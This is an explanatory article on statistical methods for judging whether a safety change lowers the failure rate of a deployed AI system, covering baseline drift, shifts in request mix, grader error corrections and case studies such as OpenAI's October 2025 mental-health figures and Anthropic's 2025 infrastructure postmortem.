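# Measuring Whether a Safety Intervention Lowers the Failure Rate of a Deployed AI System

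## The quantity to estimate and why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Companies that run AI systems for the public, such as chatbots and coding agents, often change those systems, sometimes to make harmful or unwanted behaviour rarer. A company may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message) or add a filter that blocks certain outputs. It is hard to tell whether such an intervention worked, because the frequency of unwanted behaviour also rises and falls when nobody has tried to lower it. The company has to separate the effect of its intervention from those other variations.

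### Definitions

The *failure rate* of a system is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An opportunity can be a conversation, a single request or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps). Failures in deployed systems are usually rare, so it is convenient to give the rate per 100,000 opportunities, as OpenAI does in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million interactions with the chatbot Claude in December 2025, and its estimates imply that about 76 in 100,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

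An *intervention* is a change a developer makes to lower the failure rate. The *baseline* is the failure rate the system would have had at a given time without the intervention, and *drift* is change in the baseline over time.

The failure rate at time t is p1(t) with the intervention and p0(t), the baseline, without it. Nobody can observe both for the same user at the same time, because the user talks to either the changed system or the unchanged one. Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to studies without randomisation. Any estimate of the intervention's effect needs a substitute for the unobserved rate.

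The effect is commonly stated as a difference or a ratio. The difference, p1(t) − p0(t), is the change in failures per opportunity. The *effect ratio*, p1(t) / p0(t), is the rate with the intervention as a share of the baseline in the same period, so 0.75 means a 25% reduction. If the baseline is 20 failures per 100,000 opportunities and the intervention lowers the rate to 15, the difference is −5 per 100,000 and the effect ratio is 0.75. If the baseline later doubles to 40 and the intervention still removes a quarter of the failures, the ratio stays at 0.75 but the difference becomes −10. A developer who weighs an intervention against its costs needs the difference. The ratio is often easier to apply to another period.

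The *standard error* of an estimate is how far the estimate would typically fall from its own average if the measurement were repeated many times. A *95% confidence interval* is a range, often about two standard errors either side of the estimate, calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of such repetitions. *Random assignment* means that chance alone decides which users get the intervention, so the groups with and without it differ in other respects only by chance.

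### What drift does to the comparison

The simplest evaluation compares the failure rate after the launch with the rate before it. Before the launch the developer observes p0(before), and after it p1(after). Multiplying and dividing by the unobserved p0(after) splits the ratio of the two into two factors:

p1(after) / p0(before) = [p1(after) / p0(after)] × [p0(after) / p0(before)]

The first factor on the right is the effect ratio. The second is the drift ratio, the factor by which the baseline changed between the two periods. The before-and-after ratio therefore equals the effect ratio only when the drift ratio is 1, and we cannot tell whether it is from the two observed rates alone.

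In this example, a chatbot has 5 million conversations a week and a failure rate of 20 per 100,000 in the first week, or 1,000 failures. After four weeks, the developer launches an intervention for all users that truly cuts the failure rate by 25%, then compares the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. If the baseline is flat, the developer counts 4,000 failures before and 3,000 after, which correctly gives a 25% reduction. In the other rows of the table, the baseline drifts by a constant percentage each week. Rates are four-week averages per 100,000 conversations.

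| Weekly drift | Observed rate before | Baseline after (unobserved) | Observed rate after | Drift ratio | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 25% cut |
| −5% | 18.5 | 15.1 | 11.3 | 0.81 | 39% cut |
| +5% | 21.6 | 26.2 | 19.6 | 1.22 | 9% cut |
| +8% | 22.5 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 1.36 | 2% rise |

Each week after the launch is compared with a week four weeks earlier, so the drift ratio is the weekly factor to the fourth power. If failures decline by 5% a week, the drift ratio is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. An intervention that truly cuts failures by 25% would then appear to cut them by 39%, because 0.75 × 0.81 is 0.61. Under the same drift, an intervention that did nothing would appear to cut failures by 19%. In the bottom row, the developer might well withdraw the intervention as useless, although it prevented about 1,500 failures in its first four weeks.

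Collecting more data does not remove the error from drift. With a decline of 5% a week, the developer counts about 3,710 failures before the launch and 2,266 after. If failures occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the apparent cut runs from 36% to 42%. The true cut of 25% lies far outside this interval because the interval accounts only for chance variation, not drift. Eight weeks of data on either side of the launch would narrow the interval and increase the apparent cut to 50%. Shorter periods reduce the error from drift but leave fewer failures to count. Comparing only the last week before the launch with the first week after gives an apparent cut of 29%, with an interval from 21% to 36%.

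Health researchers know this difficulty well because hospitals and governments often introduce a programme everywhere at once. The main drawback of uncontrolled before-and-after studies is that they don't account for trends already under way, according to *How to study improvement interventions*, an overview of study designs. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a care coordination service for older people that seemed to save hospital bed days, but patients may have joined just after a health crisis and have needed less care afterwards anyway. *Randomised and non-randomised studies* notes that without a control arm, it is hard to defend the assumption that no strong trend exists. Its typical case is a mass-media campaign that reaches a whole population and leaves nobody for comparison. A developer who sends a model update to every user on the same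 day faces much the same problem.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) made a prominent public claim about the effect of a safety intervention on deployed traffic. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. It estimated that responses falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less frequent across several mental-health-related areas, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. It also reported a comparison by clinicians and another on automated tests.

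| Area | Fall in production traffic, against August GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' review, against GPT-4o | Compliant responses on automated tests, August GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% |

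The clinicians' figures are lower than the production figures but do not contradict them, because the clinicians judged responses to challenging conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the August GPT-5. These differences also mean that their review cannot confirm the size of the fall in production. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

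The automated tests compare the August and October models on the same material, so a change in what users asked cannot explain the gap. But they do not measure the size of the effect in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the tests were built around cases that existing models had not yet handled well, and warns that error rates on them are not representative of average production traffic.

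The production figures measure failures in deployment, but they leave open whether drift contributed to the fall and what exactly the intervention was. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It attributed the falls for psychosis and mania, and for emotional reliance, to the model update. For self-harm, it reported a fall as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. That 65% fall can be attributed at most to the whole package, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each part contributed.

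OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record other changes around the same time. The August 15 version, the baseline for the comparison, was itself an update meant to make GPT-5's personality warmer. Parental controls arrived on September 29. On October 3, OpenAI began rolling out the retrained model and changed its routing. It had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models, and now sent them to the updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model. Comparing the whole service before and after that date would therefore differ from comparing the two versions of GPT-5 Instant. Later in October, OpenAI extended a low-cost subscription to 87 more countries and moved signed-out users to GPT-5 Instant, which may have changed the mix of people in the measured traffic. Whether any of these changes affected the failure rate much is unknown.

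OpenAI wrote that because the relevant conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can significantly affect the reported numbers. This makes errors by the grader (the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure) important. OpenAI also cautioned that its tools evolve, so "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones."

In the October addendum, the August model gave acceptable responses on 50.7% of the emotional-reliance test. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 68.8% for the same model under the same heading. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, though a revised test set or grader could account for it. Anyone who took the first score as "before" and the second as "after" would find 37% fewer failures from a model that had not changed. Within each document, the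 October model failed about 95% less often than the August one. This ratio held even though the August model's score changed, because each document tested both models the same way.

According to its published account, OpenAI estimated a much lower production failure rate for the updated system than for the August version. The clinicians' review and the automated tests also found a change in that direction. To turn the 65% to 80% into an estimate of the effect, a reader would need to know how OpenAI measured the August rate. It may have used August and September traffic, a group of users who kept the old version into October, or the old model run on recent conversations. The first would be a before-and-after comparison, while the other two would correct for most of the drift. In the account, OpenAI does not say which method it used, and it omits the dates of the measurement periods, the number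 of failures behind each percentage, the confidence intervals and the failure rates themselves. Without the failure rates, nobody outside the company can calculate the effect as a difference.

Suppose that OpenAI compared two periods eight weeks apart. For drift alone to produce a 65% fall, the baseline failure rate would have had to drop by about 12% every week, which is unlikely to result from ordinary changes in traffic. If the baseline fell by 5% a week, the true cut would be 47%, and if it rose by 5% a week, the true cut would be 76%. On these assumptions, a substantial effect is more plausible than none, but its size remains quite uncertain.

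Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, called the publication a "great first step" but objected that it gave the prevalence of mental health problems "without comparison to rates from the past few months," according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. Earlier failure rates would similarly have helped show whether the baseline was already changing before October 3. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months to a year. The company's follow-ups, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) in February and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) in May, contain no new production failure rates, although the second reports gains on internal evaluations. The November system card mentions early measurements from A/B tests, which serve two versions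 to different users in the same period, but OpenAI gave them wide error bars because the failures were so rare and the tests relatively small.

With a concurrent control, such as an A/B test, the developer keeps some users or requests on the old version and measures the baseline on them during the same weeks. A developer who cannot split users can switch the intervention on and off for the whole system and compare neighbouring periods, since the baseline has little time to change between them. If neither is possible, the developer can use time-series methods to project the baseline from the failure rate's history before the launch, sometimes using another series that the intervention could not have affected.

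## What else changes a measured failure rate

A failure rate can change because people use the system differently or because someone has altered the system. Even if neither has happened, the measured rate can change because a new grader applies a different standard. Developers can often tell these causes apart by breaking failures down by date, user, type of request and server.

### Changes in users and requests

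Some requests are much more likely than others to fail, so the overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that ordinary requests to a chatbot fail at a rate of 10 per 100,000 and sensitive ones, such as those about self-harm, at 200 per 100,000. If 10% of requests are sensitive, the overall rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per 100,000. If the sensitive share falls to 5%, perhaps because many programmers have signed up, the rate becomes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 per 100,000. The overall rate has fallen by about a third, even though the system handles each kind of request as it did before.

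A mix shift shows up as a change in the overall failure rate while the rate within each type of request stays flat. To remove its effect, the developer calculates the rate for each type and averages the rates using the same shares in both periods. The last column of the table uses shares of 90% ordinary and 10% sensitive requests. All rates are per 100,000.

| Period | Ordinary rate | Sensitive rate | Sensitive share | Overall rate | Reweighted rate |
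|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 200 | 10% | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| After, nothing else changed | 10 | 200 | 5% | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| After, intervention cuts failures by 25% | 7.5 | 150 | 5% | 14.6 | 21.8 |
| After, no intervention, milder sensitive requests | 10 | 125 | 5% | 15.8 | 21.5 |

Reweighting works in the second and third rows but fails in the fourth because of a difference that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the sensitive requests were severe and failed at 350 per 100,000, while the other half were mild and failed at 50. If the severe share falls to a quarter, the average failure rate for sensitive requests drops from 200 to 125 per 100,000. The reweighted rate then falls by 26%, almost exactly the reduction that the real intervention achieved. Finer categories would help only if someone had recorded them.

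The developer also has to classify requests by what the user asked, not by how the conversation went. Otherwise, an intervention that makes a chatbot close distressing conversations early could move some of them out of the sensitive category, and the reweighting would hide part of the intervention's effect.

Waves of misuse are a more abrupt kind of mix shift. When a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) spreads online, failures can jump within days and then fade as people lose interest. The extra failures often come from a few accounts or from nearly identical prompts. Suppose a chatbot normally has 1,000 failures a week from 950 accounts. If 50 new accounts each use a jailbreak successfully eight times in a week, failures rise by 40%, but the number of accounts with a failure rises by only about 5%. If thousands of people try the jailbreak once each, the similarity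 of their prompts is a better sign of a wave than the number of accounts.

### Changes to the system

An edit to the system prompt or to an agent's tools usually reaches all users at once, so the failure rate rises or falls abruptly at the time of the edit, often for several types of request together. The developer's own list of edits may be incomplete. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok served users of the social network X with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, and one of its staff blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

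Running the same set of requests after every update can expose such changes, since a shift in users cannot affect a fixed set. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal. This measure misses a change from a safe answer to a harmful one, because both are answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

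Many developers build on a model that another company hosts. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), these vendors change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address developers send requests to. A developer would then see a sudden change in the failure rate that nothing in its own records explains. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that alarms for software errors do not go off in these cases, and recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones.

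Chauvin and colleagues measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to each of 189 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests), recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply, and looked for shifts larger than the usual random variation. They found 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks (2.2 a year per endpoint) and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes, another host (0.8 a year per endpoint). The test also detects new hardware and software, so some of these changes may have had no effect on failures.

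Infrastructure faults can degrade responses even when the model and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the service behind its Claude models. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, and the other could exclude the most probable next word. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2 and deployed a routing fix on September 4, which took about two more weeks to reach every platform.

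Anthropic published no failure rates for the period, and the problems it described were about quality, not safety. But a similar fault could easily distort a safety evaluation. If misrouted requests failed ten times as often as others, misrouting 0.8% of them would raise the overall failure rate by 7%, and misrouting 16% would multiply it by 2.4. A safety intervention launched just before the repair would then seem to have lowered the rate.

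These bugs affected some servers and users far more than others, unlike an edit to the prompt. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Routing was "sticky", so if the wrong server handled one request, it would probably handle the user's follow-ups too. Breaking down the failure rate by platform and server type is therefore a good way to look for infrastructure faults.

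Anthropic was slow to find the cause. Its evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not at first connect them to that day's load balancing change, which had seemed routine. A developer investigating drift should therefore check every change made around the time it began, even those that seem unrelated to the model's behaviour.

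### Co-interventions and changes of grader

A co-intervention, another change made at about the same time, is the hardest cause to separate afterwards. If two safety measures start on the same day and act on the same requests, no breakdown of the data can show how much each contributed. OpenAI's 65% fall for self-harm had this problem. The data help only if the measures affect different users or requests, or start at different times. For example, parental controls that apply to teenagers' accounts are unlikely to explain a fall among adults. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, ranks simultaneous changes to the model and the prompt as the riskiest of three kinds of update, and recommends testing each change alone before testing them together.

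A new grader can change the measured failure rate even if the system's outputs stay the same. The grader may be a new reviewer, a new version of the model that judges outputs, or the same reviewer with a revised rubric. The shift appears on the date the new grader starts, which may differ from the date of the conversations. The developer can check for this shift by having the new grader rescore old outputs. Any systematic difference between the old and new scores must come from the grading, and the developer can use the outputs scored twice to correct for errors.

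### Regression to the mean

Developers often launch an intervention because a recent week had unusually many failures. The following weeks then tend to have fewer failures even if the intervention does nothing, an effect known as regression to the mean. A week's failure count depends partly on the underlying rate and partly on luck. Most weeks with unusually high counts had bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

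Suppose a type of failure occurs at random, with a steady average of 20 a week. If the developer intervenes whenever the weekly count reaches 28, chance alone will trigger an intervention about once every 19 weeks, and those weeks will average about 30 failures. The following week will average 20 as usual, so a useless intervention would appear to cut failures by a third. Chance matters less in a system with 1,000 failures a week, where random variation is only about 3%. But misuse waves and infrastructure faults also raise failures temporarily, and an intervention launched at their peak would appear to have caused the decline.

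Road-safety researchers face this problem because authorities tend to rebuild junctions and install cameras where many crashes have recently happened. Their usual correction, the empirical Bayes method, combines a site's own record with the records of similar sites. English researchers introduced it in 1981, according to the course slides *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), and the engineer Ezra Hauer later refined it. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, estimates the number of accidents to expect at a site as

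estimate = a × E + (1 − a) × x, with a = E / (E + V)

Here x is the number of accidents the site recorded, E is the average expected number at similar sites, and V is the variance of the expected numbers among those sites. If similar sites are all about equally dangerous, V is small and a is close to 1, so the formula treats an unusual count as mostly luck. If the sites differ greatly, a is close to 0 and the site's own record gets more weight. The derivation assumes that each site's accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent rare events produce, and that the expected numbers follow a gamma distribution across sites.

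Suppose a company runs the same chatbot for 200 similar business customers. In one month they average 20 failures each, and the variance of their counts is 45. Poisson variation alone would produce a variance equal to the mean, 20, so the company estimates V as the remaining 25. It adds a filter for the customer with the most failures, 38, and counts 27 the next month. Since a is 20 / (20 + 25), or 0.44, the estimate for that customer before the filter is 0.44 × 20 + 0.56 × 38, or about 30. The estimated cut is therefore 10%, rather than the 29% found by comparing 27 with 38, and 27 is well within the ordinary variation around 30.

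In one of Hauer's examples, a junction in Toronto had five accidents of a certain type in three years, while an average junction with the same traffic would have had 0.236. The formula gives an estimate of 0.927 accidents in three years, or 0.309 a year. The city then gave left-turning drivers their own green arrow, and the next year had no such accidents. Traffic had grown, which by itself would have raised the expected number for that year to 0.398. With about 0.4 accidents expected a year, a junction will have none in about two years out of three, so the accident-free year is weak evidence that the arrow helped. Hauer would draw conclusions only after pooling many such comparisons.

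Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, note that the correction matters whenever a site's record is related to the reason for studying it. If the developer set the launch date months earlier, regardless of recent failures, the same bias does not arise. The correction does not remove drift. Hauer had to adjust for traffic separately, and the preprint *Reliable crash analysis* treats the trend over time as a further confounder. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) accounted for both regression to the mean and trend when it estimated that mobile speed cameras had cut casualties in North Yorkshire and York by 36%.

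For AI systems, it may be hard to decide which customers or products are similar enough to compare. Hauer accepts that this choice always involves judgement. The formula also does not account for a real but temporary surge. If the customer's 38 failures came from a jailbreak that was about to lose popularity, an estimate of 30 for the following month would still be too high.

### An interviewing agent from March to August 2026

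Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed a deployed system in which several of these causes overlapped. Their preliminary working paper from October, *Reliability of AI Agents*, covers Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as conversation structure, latency and audio quality. Zhang and Esposito averaged these scores into an index, where higher is better, and measured its changes in standard deviations. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the video.

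Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined on May 21 and scored about half of each batch from then on. Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, so B's arrival lowered the average just as the agent seemed to be improving. Zhang and Esposito used the batches that both reviewers scored to estimate the gap between the reviewers' scores, then put every batch on A's scale.

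| Monthly trend | Raw | Adjusted for reviewers | Reviewer A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | +0.002 | +0.102 | +0.124 |
| Critical failures, in percentage points | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

The raw index shows no improvement, but the adjusted index rises clearly, by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period after smoothing. For critical failures, the raw figures exaggerate the decline because B flagged fewer of them than A did, and the adjusted decline is so uncertain that there may have been no trend. The adjustment has two limits: the gap between the reviewers on the index varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, and if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the change would not be detectable from the scores.

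A straight-line trend also hides the rise and fall in critical failures. On A's scale, the smoothed rate rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% around May 9, then fell to 2.5% by August 10. A team that launched a fix in mid-May could have claimed a 60% cut by comparing August with early May, even though the August rate was only 11% below the late-March rate.

The rise followed an update on April 12 that combined a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large rewrite of the prompt. Around that date the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the scores whether the update was responsible or, if it was, which part. The recording system also had a defect that overwrote the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected, which may have made some recordings look like failures of the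 agent.

The mix of jobs and candidates also changed. Software and engineering roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, while critical failures were rising. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August, overlapping with the summer's improvement. Reweighting to correct for these changes was impossible because the scored recordings did not include information about the job or the candidate. Zhang and Esposito think the changes are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since it was concentrated in the aspects that engineers had worked on.

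The firm's change log listed three updates that altered the agent's behaviour in production, but the index also moved between them. Zhang and Esposito estimate that this unexplained movement has a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.180. At that rate, the firm's uncertainty about the index would be as large as the April change after five weeks without evaluation, though the interval runs from 1 week to 21. Most of the movement came in a single step in late May, weeks after the previous update. Without that step, the data are consistent with no drift between updates. An unlogged change, a vendor update under a fixed model name or a different mix of candidates could have caused the step.

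Support tickets provided a check independent of the reviewers. From May to mid-September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical-issue tickets, which came from the same users through the same system, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. The absolute number of interview tickets did not fall, but it lagged behind the firm's growth. Only some candidates complain after a failure, and their readiness to complain may have changed, so Zhang and Esposito treat the tickets as evidence of the direction and rough size of the change.

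The paper states that its data do not identify the causal effect of evaluation on the agent's performance, because no part of the deployment went without evaluation. It also does not attribute the changes around each update to the update itself, since each comparison uses only four batches. If every recording is treated as independent, the April rise in the index has a p-value of 0.008, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. If the calculation allows for influences shared by all recordings in a batch, the p-value is 0.29.

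## Counting failures consistently

In the study of the interviewing agent, a stricter second reviewer made an improving system look as if it wasn't improving. A developer can avoid this kind of error by counting failures the same way in every period and for both versions of the system. The developer writes down what counts as a failure, chooses a denominator, and grades a random sample of traffic. People then check some of the grades to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

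### Definition, denominator and sample

A failure definition should be precise enough that two reviewers working separately would agree on most conversations. It also has to cover cases that the intervention creates. For example, if a new filter blocks a harmful reply before the user sees it, the reply counts as a failure under a definition based on what the model generated, but not under one based on what the user received. Either definition can be reasonable, but the developer should choose before the launch, when nobody knows which would make the result look better.

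A model grader may not apply the definition in its prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety graders and found that they mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when their instructions set a different one. People therefore have to grade some of the same conversations using the written definition, so that the developer can compare their verdicts with the model's.

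The denominator should be something the intervention is unlikely to change. Suppose 100,000 conversations average ten requests each and contain 20 failures in total, or 2 per 100,000 requests. If the intervention makes the chatbot ask more clarifying questions, the average conversation may grow to 12 requests. With the same 20 failures, the rate per request falls by 17%, although users are no safer. Counting by conversation avoids this problem, but a chatbot that refuses more often may prompt people to start new conversations, which increases that denominator too. Another option is to measure the share of user-days with at least one failure, counting one user-day for each day a person uses the system.

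The sample should give every conversation a known chance of selection, under the same rule in each period. User reports and incident counts don't meet this condition, and they are especially poor measures when the intervention changes how often people notice failures. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 failures a week and users report 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. An intervention cuts failures to 750 but also adds a line explaining how to report a bad answer, which raises the reported share to 8%. Reports rise to 60, so failures seem to have increased by 20%. If the intervention had instead made failures subtler without making them rarer, reports would have fallen. When the intervention is a monitor, it can raise incident counts in a similar way, because staff will open incidents for failures that nobody would have seen before. Reports are still useful for finding kinds of failure that the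 definition left out.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of non-failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let r be the true failure rate, f the share of conversations the grader flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged conversations are the failures it catches plus the false positives, which are harmless conversations it flags by mistake:

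f = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and an intervention cuts the failure rate from 20 to 15 per 100,000 conversations. Before the intervention, the grader flags 16 real failures and about 100 harmless conversations per 100,000, or 116. Afterwards it flags 12 real failures and about 100 harmless conversations, or 112. The flagged count therefore falls by only about 3%, although the true failure rate fell by 25%. The correction recovers the true rates of 20 and 15 per 100,000. For the rate before the intervention, the calculation is (0.00116 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.799, which is about 0.0002.

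This works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless conversations and count how many the grader flagged. With a true specificity of 99.9%, they should find about 10, but chance could easily produce 5 or 15. The table shows how slightly different counts change the corrected rates (per 100,000) for the same flagged rates of 116 and 112.

| False positives in 10,000 checks | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Estimated effect |
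|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.91% | 32.5 | 27.5 | 15% cut |
| 10 | 99.90% | 20.0 | 15.0 | 25% cut |
| 11 | 99.89% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 67% cut |
| 12 | 99.88% | −5.0 | −10.0 | Impossible |

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate. If the grader scores n conversations, and people check m failures and k non-failures to estimate its errors, the variance is approximately

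[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/k] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For rare failures, r² is tiny and (1 − r)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about specificity matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity. With 10,000 checked non-failures, the specificity term alone gives a standard error of about 40 per 100,000, twice the failure rate. Grading more conversations by machine shrinks only the first term.

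An example from Edwards and colleagues shows the same problem in medicine. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier validation study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

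The difference between the two rates is easier to estimate than their ratio. In every row of the table, the corrected rates differ by 5 per 100,000, because the false positives cancel when the developer subtracts one flagged rate from the other. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader multiplies the true difference by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.799, so a true difference of 5 per 100,000 appears as about 4.

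Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the grader with the highest J. That may not suit very rare failures, because J doesn't account for the random noise that false positives add. In one of their examples, Judge A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while Judge B has 57% and 92%. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. But at 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, Judge A would flag about 15% of traffic and Judge B only 8%, and detecting the same difference would take about 10% fewer conversations with Judge B. Their simulations used much higher violation rates, from 1% to 50%.

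### Combining machine and human grades

Prediction-powered inference corrects the machine's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's average grade on a large sample and subtract its average error on a small sample that people have also graded. With 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

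estimate = (1/N) × Σ machine grade − (1/n) × Σ (machine grade − human grade)

The first sum runs over the N conversations that only the machine graded, and the second over the n that both the machine and people graded. If the machine flags 116 per 100,000 in the large sample, and in the small sample it flags 96 more per 100,000 than people do, the estimate is 20 per 100,000. The method works whatever the cause of the machine's errors, as long as the conversations people check are a random sample of the same traffic.

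For rare failures, this basic version can be less precise than ignoring the machine. A grader with 99.9% specificity makes about 104 errors per 100,000 conversations, five times the number of failures, and the small sample has to measure the balance of those errors. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the machine:

estimate = average human grade + λ × (machine average in the large sample − machine average in the small sample)

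With a λ of 0, the estimate uses only the human grades, and with a λ of 1, it is the basic version. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine grader is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. In the running example, the best λ is only about 0.14, and it reduces the variance by about 11% compared with human grades alone. If the specificity were 99.99%, the variance would fall by about half.

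The grader is more effective when used to decide which conversations people read. Reviewers check a large share of the flagged conversations and a small share of the rest, and the developer weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the grader flags 1,160 of 1 million conversations. Reviewers read half of those and 1 in 50 of the others, or about 20,000 unflagged conversations. They find 80 failures among the flagged conversations and 1 among the unflagged. Each failure in the flagged group counts as 2 and each in the unflagged group counts as 50, so the estimate is 80 × 2 + 1 × 50 = 210 failures, or 21 per 100,000. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 394 per 100,000.

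Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the grader missed. In this example, the estimate would be 16 if reviewers had found no unflagged failures and 26 if they had found two. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by lowering the grader's threshold, so that it flags more conversations and misses fewer failures. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops the general theory of choosing which items people label while keeping confidence intervals valid. It treats prediction-powered inference as the special case in which every item is equally likely to be labeled.

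The next table compares the number of human checks needed to estimate a true failure rate of 20 per 100,000 with a standard error of 2 per 100,000. It assumes unlimited machine grading, reviewers who make no mistakes and, except in the last row, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| Method | Approximate human checks |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, random checks | 4,000,000 |
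| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2,600,000 |
| Human grades alone | 500,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 445,000 |
| Oversampling flagged conversations | 110,000 |
| Oversampling, with a looser threshold that flags 1% of traffic and catches 98% of failures | 29,000 |

The first two rows agree with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the conversations for human checking are chosen at random. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless prefers Rogan-Gladen because that correction allows the human-checked set to have a different failure rate from the traffic. A developer could reuse conversations checked in March for a June estimate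 even if the baseline had drifted, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference would need a new human-checked sample in June.

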